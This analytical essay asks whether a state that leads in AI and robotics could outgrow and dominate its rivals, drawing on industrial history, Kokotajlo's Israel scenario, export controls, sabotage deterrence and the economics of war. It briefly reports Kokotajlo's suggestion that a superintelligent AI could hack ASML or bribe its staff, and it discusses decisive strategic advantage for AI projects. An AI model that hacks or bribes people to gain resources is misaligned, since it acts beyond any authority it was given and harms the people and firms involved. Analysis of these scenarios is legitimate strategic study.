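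### Space resources and nuclear weapons

Even a very large lead could be temporary, because if technology eventually reached its limits, the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would make its lead permanent. A country with 60% of output could improve its position only if being first allowed it to take more than 60% of the energy, and Davidson leaves open whether that is likely.

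Even a huge economic lead might not let a country dominate its rivals, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, argued in a reply to the Forethought essay. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about a thousand times North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that he should have addressed this, but answered that so large an economic lead would bring better technology, which would at some point probably let the leader disable an enemy's nuclear forces. That is possible, but it adds another uncertain step between outgrowing other countries and commanding them.

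### Britain's lead, 1750 to 1913

Britain's industry did pull far ahead of everyone else's, and other countries then caught up. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing, in percent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
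| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

By 1913, Britain's share had fallen to 13.6% and Germany's had risen to 14.8%, according to tables from Kennedy's 1987 book reproduced in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (2005). Another set of estimates, from Fordham University, puts Britain's share much higher in 1870, at 31.8%, but shows a fall to 14.0% by 1913. The two sets differ on how high Britain's share rose, but both show that it lost most of its lead within a few decades.

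A larger economy does not always grow faster. In 1750 China manufactured about 17 times as much as Britain, but by 1860 Britain had drawn level. Macmillan's figures for industry per head imply that Britain had roughly a sixteenth of China's population at the time. Britain overtook China because it had coal and new methods, and China did not adopt the methods. By 1913 China's industry per head had fallen to less than half its 1750 level, so countries that failed to copy Britain could decline in absolute terms as well as relative to Britain.

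Germany's catching up with Britain before the First World War supports the objection about copying. Germany's industry per head in 1860 was close to Britain's in 1800, so Germany was about 60 years behind. In 1880 it was 50 years behind, and by 1913 little more than 30. Davidson's example has a constant lag and accelerating growth, whereas Germany's lag shrank and British growth slowed. From the early 1870s to the years just before the war, British industrial output doubled while Germany's quadrupled, according to Fordham University.

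Once British methods had spread, population again helped to determine how countries ranked in industrial output. In 1913 Germany produced more than Britain without being better at manufacturing. Its industrial output per head was about a quarter lower, but it had about one and a half times as many people. Broadberry and Burhop (2007) find that output per worker in manufacturing was similar in the two countries between 1871 and 1938. The United States also had a larger population than Britain, and it passed Britain in industrial output per head as well. Its income per head moved ahead of Britain's during the 1890s, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*.

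In 1774 Britain passed laws against exporting textile technology and against textile workers emigrating to America. According to Atlas Obscura, the textile worker Samuel Slater decided to leave after seeing a Philadelphia newspaper's offer of £100 to people with his skills. Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization* says Britain banned skilled workers from leaving until 1825 and textile machinery exports until 1843, but many workers left anyway.

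Britain's bans may have delayed the competition even though they could not prevent it. Britain's share of manufacturing kept rising while they were in force and for decades afterwards, and Germany and the United States made most of their gains after Britain had lifted the bans.

Copying was also far from universal. *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* finds that industry in poorer regions such as Latin America, Asia and Africa grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, two centuries after Britain's industrial revolution began. The countries that caught up early had skilled workers, capital and coal of their own. If robots could supply the skills, a poor country would still need the capital and energy.

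### How Britain escaped its dependence on land

Britain's rise also resembles Binder's scenario because its economy grew faster once it depended less on an input that nobody could produce more of, in this case land. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates how much the limited supply of land held back the English economy between 1250 and 1870.

Records of wages and population in England suggest that productivity hardly improved between 1300 and 1630. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

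Bouscasse and colleagues describe output as

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

where A is productivity, Z is land, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α measures how much output depends on land. They estimate that it was 0.54 before the industrial revolution and had fallen to 0.29 by 1860. They infer the fall from land rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 while capital and the workforce grew very fast. If land had remained as important as before, rents should have soared.

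With land fixed, doubling both capital and labour would have raised output by only 38% at the old value of α, but by 64% at the 1860 value. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by 5% per decade after 1810. If they assume that land stayed as important as before, the estimate rises to 16%. Much of what looks like faster technical progress therefore came from production depending less on land.

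Coal let England and Wales escape the limit that land had placed on their energy supply. Before steam engines, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land to grow food or wood. Between 1700 and 1850, England and Wales increased their use of coal twentyfold, while energy from all other sources rose by about 70%. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of their energy.

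Robots could make output less dependent on labour, as coal made it less dependent on land, and the effect could be much larger. In the textbook formula, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%. If automation halved labour's exponent of two-thirds, as coal roughly halved land's, doubling capital would raise output by 59%. With full automation, it would raise output by 100%. Britain never came close to eliminating its dependence on land, so the growth of its industrial output, which doubled about every 25 years in the century after the 1780s, sets no upper limit on how fast a robot economy could grow.

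### Would robots repeat Britain's rise and decline?

A country that automated first could rise as Britain did. Whether it kept its lead would depend on how many times its output doubled before others copied it. In 1880 Germany was 50 years behind Britain, but because growth was slow, Britain had only three and a half times as much industry per head. If output doubled every year, a follower five years behind would have a thirty-second of the leader's industry. Followers would have to copy the leader within a year or two to remain competitive.

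Other countries might copy the leader's AI models quickly, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Factories and chip-making equipment take longer to copy. A leader that controlled one essential machine for five years could therefore gain far more than Britain did from decades of restricting access to its technology. But a leader with few natural resources might have to sell that machine to pay for imports, and the buyers could then study it.

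If the methods did spread, population would no longer decide which country came out ahead, although it helped Germany do so in 1913. The advantage would go to countries with the most factories, energy and ore, and to those willing to reinvest the most. Britain's rivals had coal too, and Germany's output rose from about a fifteenth of Britain's in the early 1820s to two-fifths in the early 1880s. China already has the largest industrial base and is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. So even if the United States led in AI, it might lose its lead to China if it could not stop others from using the technology, much as Britain lost its lead to the United States.

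## A small country with a head start, and how larger powers could stop it

In a discussion of the Forethought essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Davidson that copying would be too slow to matter. He also argued that with a six-month lead in superhuman AI, China "or even maybe Israel" could outgrow the rest of the world, provided there was no war or trade embargo.

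Israel has about 10 million people, so this scenario is the most extreme version of the idea that robots could let a small state overtake larger ones. Israel's industry would have to grow extraordinarily fast, and larger powers would have to not intervene.

### The Israel scenario

Kokotajlo assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself very quickly. He takes his speeds from *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, in which AI research eventually runs at a hundred times its normal pace. He first gives Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but drops this version partway through his comment because the United States would soon catch up. He then simply assumes that Israel has superintelligence and the United States needs six more months to get it, a set-up he calls unlikely.

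Israel's AI would first earn money by designing medicines, games, films and software for the world market. Israel would spend the income on minerals and other materials and convert its factories to make cheap, effective robots. Within months it would be close to covering its desert with fusion reactors and mines. By the time American companies began converting their own factories, Israel would have large numbers of advanced robots and weapons. Kokotajlo adds that Israel would eventually have to take territory, or resources in space, to keep the rest of the world from catching up.

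Israel would also keep the robots for itself and sell products, such as films, from which buyers can learn nothing about manufacturing. It would then avoid the choice a technological leader usually faces, between selling technology that others can copy and giving up the income.

He also argues that if technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and that an army from any year of the twentieth century would have had little chance against one from 50 years later. This overstates what a lead in knowledge can do by itself. An American general who received the blueprints of a 1995 fighter jet in 1945 could not have built one, because nobody made the alloys or computer chips it required. Superhuman AI could shorten the work of building those industries, but the dispute is over how much.

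### Davidson's replies

Davidson agreed that the leader would win if it could get more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the end of the intelligence explosion. But he thought it was hard to know whether capital could double in under three months so soon after the explosion. He added that fast physical growth would be more plausible if the intelligence explosion came later, since robots would have had more time to improve.

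Davidson also doubted that existing companies would help on the leader's terms. An AI company would grow fastest by using the machines and skills of firms such as ASML, and those firms could demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the AI company instead. Davidson answered that ASML keeps its secrets in its employees' heads and on machines with no internet connection. He added that its suppliers would be little help at first, because ASML's factories contain many years of their output.

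Davidson's argument is stronger than Kokotajlo's, unless the leader can also stop others from getting superhuman AI. ASML has bargaining power because it can wait a few months and deal with the runner-up instead. If the leader sabotaged its rivals' AI for years, ASML would have nobody else to deal with. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

He also asked why the winner would be Israel. An Israeli AI company would have most of its suppliers and customers abroad, so its growth would enrich many countries unless the government took control of it. Kokotajlo had imagined the company and the government working closely together, but thought the company could outgrow the world even without the government's help. In that case it makes less sense to ask which state wins, since the state would depend on the company more than the reverse.

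Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed less than their argument suggests. Kokotajlo put the probability that superintelligent AI could develop microscopic self-building machines within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

### Whether a lead lasts

A six-month lead at the start of an intelligence explosion may be shorter by the end. Kokotajlo found this problem in his own earlier argument, made in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that a lead can bring world domination even if AI develops gradually. He had reasoned that a 30-year technological lead has been enough to dominate since the industrial revolution, so if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough.

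Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) corrects a mistake in this argument, that of treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a company has 300 secret ideas and the world discovers 100 a year, the company is three years ahead of its rivals. If the pace rises to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months.

A leader that makes all its own discoveries can keep its lead in time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

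This correction hurts small states most, because they normally produce a small share of the world's discoveries. It would hurt Israel less if one Israeli company's AI did most of the important research. Kokotajlo guesses that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably turn that into a decisive advantage. An Israeli company with 5% of the world's computing power would struggle to reach that share.

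### How long a head start would have to be

The arithmetic is simple if both states grow at the same rate once they start. If a state begins at 1/R of its rival's size, has a head start of L and doubles in time T, it ends up at

2^(L/T) / R

of its rival's size. To draw level, it needs log₂(R) doublings before the rival starts.

The American economy is roughly 50 times the size of Israel's. Davidson puts physical capital at four times yearly output. By that ratio, Israel would have about $2.4 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world some $400 trillion, or about 170 times as much.

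| Size of rival | Doublings needed | Head start needed, doubling yearly | Head start needed, doubling every three months | Doubling time needed with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 5 months | 115 days |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 10 months | 55 days |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 5.6 years | 17 months | 32 days |
| 170 times | 7.4 | 7.4 years | 22 months | 25 days |

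With a six-month lead, Israel's industry would have to double every 32 days to match that of the United States, and every 25 days to match everyone else's combined. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the same lead would raise Israel's industry from 2% to 2.8% of America's. A two-year lead would raise it only to 8%.

These figures assume that growth starts at full speed. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, growth starts much more slowly. With half of output reinvested and a half-year lag on new capital, the economy takes 6.6 years to quadruple. If Israeli industry followed that path while American industry did not grow, it would still be only 8% as large as American industry at the end of that period.

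The income from films and medicines would help less than Kokotajlo expects. The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on medicines and software. If Israel captured all of that for six months and spent it on machines, its capital would rise from $2.4 trillion to $3.9 trillion. That is less than one of the 7.4 doublings it needs to overtake the rest of the world, so Kokotajlo's scenario depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Binder's speculative solar design, which doubles in 16 days, is fast enough, but it covers only energy.

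### Catching up by consuming less

A state without a head start could still overtake a larger one by reinvesting more of its output. If the small state grows at a continuous rate g₁ and its rival at a lower rate g₂, the time it needs is

t = ln(R) / (g₁ − g₂)

In Binder's example, industry grows at a rate of 0.8 a year with full reinvestment and 0.4 with half. At those rates, a state one-fiftieth the size of its rival would catch up in 9.8 years if it reinvested everything and its rival reinvested half. With a two-year head start, during which its industry doubled each year, the small state would begin at 4/50 of its rival's size and need another 6.3 years.

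A small state could take this route without secret technology or a doubling time of a few weeks. But its people would have to give up nearly all the benefits of their new industry for a decade, and the rival could stop them from catching up without using force. If the rival raised its growth rate from 0.4 to 0.6 by consuming less, the small state would need almost 20 years instead of ten, and if the rival matched the small state's rate, the small state would never catch up.

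The small state would also run out of room. After 9.8 years its industry would be 2,500 times its original size, or 50 times as large as American industry today. If solar panels covered all of Israel's roughly 22,000 square kilometres, including the cities, they would generate about one terawatt on average, or twice the electricity that the United States now uses. Fusion reactors would remove the need for sunlight, but at today's energy use per unit of output, industry of that size would release about 30 times as much heat as Israel receives from the sun.

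Better technology could reduce the energy use several times over, but not enough. A small state would have to build most of its industry at sea, in space or on other countries' land long before it caught up with larger powers this way, and foreign governments could tax or seize what it built there. Larger states would reach the same limit later, and a large, sunny country such as Australia later still.

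### Kokotajlo's latest forecast

Kokotajlo now expects the race to begin very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast he co-authored, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, and he expected it sooner than anyone else in the group.

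Their main reason is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which puts it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Simple extrapolations of several other trends also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so the calculation is uncertain, but the evidence that AI research is accelerating is strong.

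None of this makes the Israel scenario more likely, because the company is American and the forecast covers research and office work. It doesn't cover how fast factories can double. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would begin with the robots available that year, most of them Chinese and few useful in a factory. If Davidson is right that later dates leave more time for robots to improve, then Kokotajlo's earlier dates make it harder to turn a six-month lead in AI into a lead in industry.

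Secrecy may also fail. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Israel's intelligence services might be able to do the same. Theft would help a small state keep up with the leader, but theft alone could not put it six months ahead.

### Withholding chips and magnets

The main tools for an embargo, which Kokotajlo's scenario excludes, already exist. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines there. The United States has loosened its controls at times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip from an earlier generation, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, but Nvidia's newest chips remained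 off limits.

The US government has also considered capping how many AI chips friendly countries can buy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close allies buy American AI chips freely and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over the following years. Israel was not among the 18. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. A future administration could bring it back, and would have a much stronger reason to do so if it saw a small ally pulling ahead in AI.

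China can do the same with magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and within weeks a shortage forced Ford to close a car plant in Chicago for several days. In October 2025 China announced much wider rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. In November it suspended those rules for a year as part of a truce with the United States, but it kept the April licences. From late December it will also require export licences for robot joints and software, which will give it direct control over parts that a small state's robot industry would need.

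A state with a head start in AI would already own many chips, and an embargo would limit its growth but leave it those chips. The faster its industry grew, the sooner its stockpiles of imported parts would run out. A stockpile that would last a little over three years if industry doubled every year would last less than four months if industry doubled every 32 days.

But speed would also help the small state because governments are slow to coordinate. Export controls on chips took years to develop, and smugglers and foreign subsidiaries still get around them. If a small state needed only six months, it might obtain the goods it needed before its rivals agreed on which ones to ban. An embargo would therefore work well against an economy that doubles every year, but not reliably against one that doubles every month.

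### Cutting off the AI

A government can cut off a hosted AI model much faster than it can cut off chip supplies. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer.

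The cut-off lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day.

An automated industry that ran on such a model would have stopped. An 18-day pause would have left an industry that had been doubling every year only about 3% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and one that had been doubling every 32 days about a third smaller. A longer cut-off would do far more damage, and the threat alone could force a small state to give up its plans.

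The June order was also poorly targeted, since American customers lost access too. A better-designed order could have spared them. But even a precise cut-off would fail against a state that had developed its own AI, as Israel has in Kokotajlo's scenario, or that ran a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers. Almost any country could run such a model, though it would be some months behind the best AI. A cut-off is most useful against a small state that has cheap energy and good factories but rents its AI from the United States. Such a state is much more likely to exist than one with its own superintelligence.

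### Blockade

A blockade could stop ore, fuel and machinery as well as chips. Almost all of Israel's goods trade travels by sea, and recent attacks suggest that even a weak enemy can disrupt it. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea that they linked to Israel. Traffic at Eilat, Israel's only Red Sea port, almost stopped. Israel avoided serious shortages because its much larger Mediterranean ports stayed open, but a major navy could close those too.

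Kokotajlo thinks a blockade might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a state needs to get started, a minimum that NASA left unknown in 1980. If an advanced robot economy could begin with the contents of a few Israeli factories and the minerals of the Negev desert, a blockade would come too late. Nothing in Binder's data suggests that these would be enough. The economy he describes needs iron, copper, aluminium and large amounts of energy in proportion to its size, and Israel imports most of its metal.

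A blockade is also dangerous for the states that impose it. Japan responded to the American oil embargo of 1941 by going to war. A small state that expected to be much stronger within a year might try to hold out or attack the blockading fleet. The fleet might lose if Kokotajlo is right about the military value of a six-month lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that great powers should rely on the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert hacking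 to spoil the training of a model, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. To keep the situation stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let other states inspect their projects so that nobody attacks by mistake.

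Sabotage suits the larger powers in the Israel scenario because they would only have to delay the small state long enough to cancel its head start. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, slowing the country's programme without ending it. A delay like that matters little in a contest that lasts decades, but even a few months could decide one in which the leader is only six months ahead.

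A small state would be especially exposed. It might have only two or three large data centres and could hardly put them far from its cities. It could threaten to retaliate in kind, and Israel, for example, is very good at this kind of operation. But a larger rival has more data centres and can withstand losing some.

The plan works only if rivals notice the bid in time. They could miss an intelligence explosion inside one guarded building, or mistake an ordinary AI project for the start of one. Factories, mines and power plants are much easier to see, because satellites can photograph them. If industry doubled yearly, rivals would have years to recognise what was happening. They would still have to decide what counts as a bid for dominance, since a factory that makes robots for export looks the same as one that makes robots to build more factories.

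### Why promises would be hard to trust

A rising state could try to avoid all this by promising not to abuse its future strength. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such promises often fail. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. But a rising state can't credibly promise to honour that settlement, because it will later be strong enough to demand a better one. Its rival may therefore choose to fight while it still has the advantage.

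Suppose two states dispute something that is worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each of them 15. Today the larger state has a 90% chance of winning. It can expect 90 − 15 = 75 from fighting now. Once the small state has caught up, each will have a 50% chance. The small state could then expect 50 − 15 = 35 from a war, so it would accept no settlement that gave it less, and the larger state could get at most 65. Since 65 is less than 75, the larger state does better by attacking now. In general, attack pays when

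p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the larger state's chances of winning now and later, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war to each side as shares of what they are fighting over. In the example, 0.40 is greater than 0.30.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger of war depends on how fast power shifts. If the larger state's chances of winning a war fell by one percentage point a year for 40 years, the two states could adjust their settlement every year, and no single year's change would be worth a war. If its chances fell by the same 40 points within a few months, there would be no time to adjust. Exponential growth concentrates the change at the end. A state that begins at a fiftieth of its rival's size needs 5.6 doublings to reach equality, and it is still only a quarter of its rival's size when two remain. Those last two take two years if the state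 doubles yearly, or about two months if it doubles every 32 days.

The larger state would also have a third choice that the simple model leaves out, which is to wait for its own AI. With yearly doubling, a six-month lead would gain Israel so little that no American government would go to war over it. The larger state would have a motive for a preventive attack only if the small state were on course to win.

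Kokotajlo's conditions therefore conflict. The faster the small state's industry grows, the more reason its rivals have to attack or blockade it, so a scenario with very fast growth and no interference is less likely than it looks. The small state's best option would be to finish before anyone noticed, but a secret build-up would frighten its rivals most if they discovered it.

### Gubrud's warning

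Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, described this danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He considered molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that could build things atom by atom and copy themselves in perhaps 15 minutes. He argued that a country that started an arms build-up late would be at a two-to-one disadvantage for every generation of machines it missed. Even an advantage of a few to one might let the stronger side strike first with confidence, so each side would feel strong pressure to begin early.

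Gubrud thought a state that knew its technology or resources were slightly inferior might start building in secret. Once its enemies found out, it might feel forced to use its advantage before losing it. An established superpower might attack a fast-growing smaller competitor to prevent it from catching up. His argument does not depend on governments being hostile, because the fear of falling behind would be enough to make them act this way.

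He also anticipated much of Binder's argument. He argued that people, not materials or technology, had always limited the scale of industry and war, and that AI able to replace them would produce a fully automated war machine. A nation's military potential would then depend first on its position in the technology race and second on its natural resources, and he thought most nations had enough of those. He named Israel among the countries that would join the race.

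Gubrud said that AI alone would lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", but noted that ordinary factories would probably copy themselves much more slowly than molecular machines. That difference matters more than he allowed. A government can lose an arms race overnight when machines copy themselves every 15 minutes. When copying takes a year, it falls behind by two to one only if it ignores its rival's new mines and power plants for that whole year. Rivals in Binder's economy would therefore be under pressure but still have time to talk.

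Gubrud thought it very unlikely that any country would gain a decisive lead, because even a few years' lead would be extremely expensive and others would be close behind. He recommended agreements, verified by inspectors, not to build up huge arsenals or the factories for them. He argued that these agreements would be much easier to set up before a confrontation than during one. Inspections could ease the problem Fearon describes, at least for factories. They would work less well for software, because inspectors would find it harder to tell what an AI model will be able to do next month than to count assembly lines.

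### Nuclear weapons

Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, but outside experts estimate that it has about 90 warheads. In Fearon's terms, these raise the cost of war. If a war would cost each side 60 instead of 15, attacking would be worthwhile for the larger state only if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 120 percentage points, which is impossible. A nuclear-armed state would therefore be much safer from invasion while it built up its industry than a state without nuclear weapons, such as Denmark.

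Nuclear weapons would be much less useful for deterring the other measures. No government would believe a threat of nuclear war over a refusal to sell chips or a computer virus that ruins a training run. The threat would be more believable against a naval blockade, which is an act of war that could threaten the country's survival, though less believable than against an invasion. A small nuclear power could therefore probably count on avoiding an invasion but not an embargo, and Kokotajlo's scenario excludes both.

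The deterrent might also lose value if the larger state got superhuman AI soon afterwards. Gubrud expected advanced manufacturing to provide shelters and huge numbers of interceptors, which would weaken limited nuclear forces before large ones. He thought states that fell behind in technology would respond by building more warheads. A small state starts with fewer warheads and has less land to hide them on.

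### Allies

An ally could sell the small state chips, share AI models and keep shipping routes open, which are needs that nuclear weapons can't meet. Only the United States could now do all three for Israel, but it would be among the countries Israel was overtaking, which makes the full scenario very hard to achieve. American support would probably last only as long as officials believed they could control the result or would share in it.

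A small state has better prospects if it only wants to be safe from a larger neighbour. If the neighbour is three times its size, it needs only 1.6 doublings to match it. A two-year head start would be enough if its industry doubled every year once growth was under way, and it would not need fusion reactors or a superintelligence of its own. The United States would have little reason to object if the neighbour was a common enemy, and might supply the chips and the AI. The neighbour might still attack before the balance shifted, so a promise of American protection during those two years could matter as much as the robots. China could offer its own partners the same bargain, with magnets and robots in place of the most advanced chips.

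## Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates: what robots would not supply

Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are middle powers, states with substantial industrial or diplomatic strength that cannot on their own match the United States or China. All three rely on American protection against a stronger or more hostile neighbour, so a robot industry would be valuable to them even if it only made them safer. Each lacks different resources. Japan has an excellent machine industry but hardly any oil or ore. South Korea has a shrinking number of young workers, and the Emirates have energy and money but only about a million citizens.

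| | Japan | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–64 | 73 million | 36 million | 9 million, mostly foreigners |
| Forecast for 2050 | 55 million | 24 million | growing through immigration |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 452 | 1,066 | no published figure |
| Average energy use | 0.55 TW | 0.40 TW | 0.16 TW |
| Fuel | imports over 80% of its energy | imports about 80% | produces far more oil than it uses |
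| Metal ores | imports nearly all | imports nearly all | imports bauxite and iron ore |
| Land | 365,000 km² | 98,000 km² | 71,000 km² |
| Chips | leading maker of chip equipment and materials | largest maker of memory chips | no advanced plants |
| Machine tools | one of the three largest makers | one of the ten largest | almost none |
| Advanced AI | buys American chips and models freely | the same, and trains some models of its own | needs American export licences |

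The 2050 forecasts come from government statisticians in Japan and South Korea. The energy figures are rounded from the Energy Institute's yearly review. They cover all energy, including fuel for cars and furnaces, averaged over the year. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts.

The robot figures are for 2025 and come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. China has by far the most robots, but it ranks 19th in robots per worker, with 193 per 10,000. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) puts Singapore second, at 873, and Sweden and Denmark ahead of the United States. Small, rich countries are already good at replacing factory workers with machines, but this has not made them great powers.

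### Japan's dependence on oil before 1941

Japanese officers who studied Germany's defeat in the First World War concluded that a country under blockade would lose a long war however well its army fought. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces how this conclusion led to a search for self-sufficiency and then to a programme of conquest. In 1931 the army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, which had coal, iron and farmland. In 1937 Japan went to war with the rest of China.

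That war made Japan more dependent, because it used up oil, steel and copper that Japan had to buy abroad. By the late 1930s the United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil and most of its scrap iron. In 1940 the US government restricted sales of aviation fuel and then stopped exports of scrap. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, it froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same.

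Japan had roughly 43 million barrels of oil in storage. In October the navy's chief of staff told his colleagues that the fleet was burning 400 tonnes an hour, or about 25 million barrels a year, not counting the army or industry. The leadership decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while it still had the fuel, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect that advance.

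In the 1930s Japan's government thought it had too many people for its land, a problem that cheap robot labour would not have solved. In 1936 it adopted a plan to settle a million farming households in Manchuria. More factories staffed by robots would have needed more imported ore and oil, so an embargo would have hurt Japan at least as much. But labour became scarce once the war grew. From 1939 Japan brought hundreds of thousands of Koreans, many by force, to work in its mines and factories, and robots could have done that work.

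Robots might have helped most with synthetic fuel. Japan had plenty of coal, and Germany was already turning coal into oil, using roughly five tonnes of coal for each tonne of oil. At that ratio, 30 million barrels a year would have taken about 20 million tonnes of coal, around a third of what Japan's mines produced in 1940. The government planned to make about 14 million barrels in 1943 but managed less than a tenth of that because it lacked high-pressure steel vessels, catalysts and engineers. Skilled robots could have mined the coal and built many of the vessels. Having such robots by the mid-1930s might have removed Japan's most urgent reason for attacking the Indies, though it would still have lacked copper, rubber, bauxite and good iron ore.

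Japan's later history shows how much a country without ore can grow when others are willing to sell. Its steel output rose from about 5 million tonnes in 1950 to 119 million in 1973, doubling about every five years, almost entirely with foreign ore and, increasingly, foreign coal. Japan had failed to secure raw materials by building an empire. It could buy them after losing that empire only because the United States kept the sea routes open and let Japan sell in the American market. A robot industry that doubled every year would need much more of the same goodwill, because its demand for materials would grow far faster.

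### South Korea's missing workers

South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.75 children per woman in 2024, below the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. In the government's central forecast, the working-age population falls by a third by 2050 and by more than half by 2072. The army had already shrunk by a fifth in six years, to about 450,000 troops in 2025, and it faces a North Korean army of over a million.

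South Korea automated its factories early. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* reports 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024, after average growth of 7% a year since 2019. The federation's newer figure for 2025 is 1,066, which is 13% lower. The difference probably comes from revised data, because South Korean factories installed 30,000 robots that year.

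Those 30,000 robots may be just about enough to keep factories going. South Korea has roughly 400,000 industrial robots. If it retires 4% of them a year, the world average, it adds a net 14,000 a year. If its 3.8 million manufacturing workers decline by a third over 25 years, it loses about 50,000 workers a year. Each additional robot would then have to do the work of three or four people, which is conceivable, as it is in China. However, manufacturing employs only a minority of South Koreans, and industrial robots do not fill jobs in hospitals, on building sites or in the army.

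In a broader estimate published in 2025, the Bank of Korea calculated that ageing would shrink the country's GDP by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050, and that adopting AI could reduce the fall to 5.9%. The estimate covers AI that makes workers more productive, but not machines that replace them altogether.

Evidence on incomes from other countries is more encouraging. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Secular Stagnation?* (2017) that income per head had not grown more slowly since 1990 in countries that aged faster. In later work they traced this partly to robots, which firms adopt when the middle-aged workers who do most manual factory work become scarce. But a country whose income per head keeps growing while its population halves may still fall behind its neighbours in total output, which matters more for military strength.

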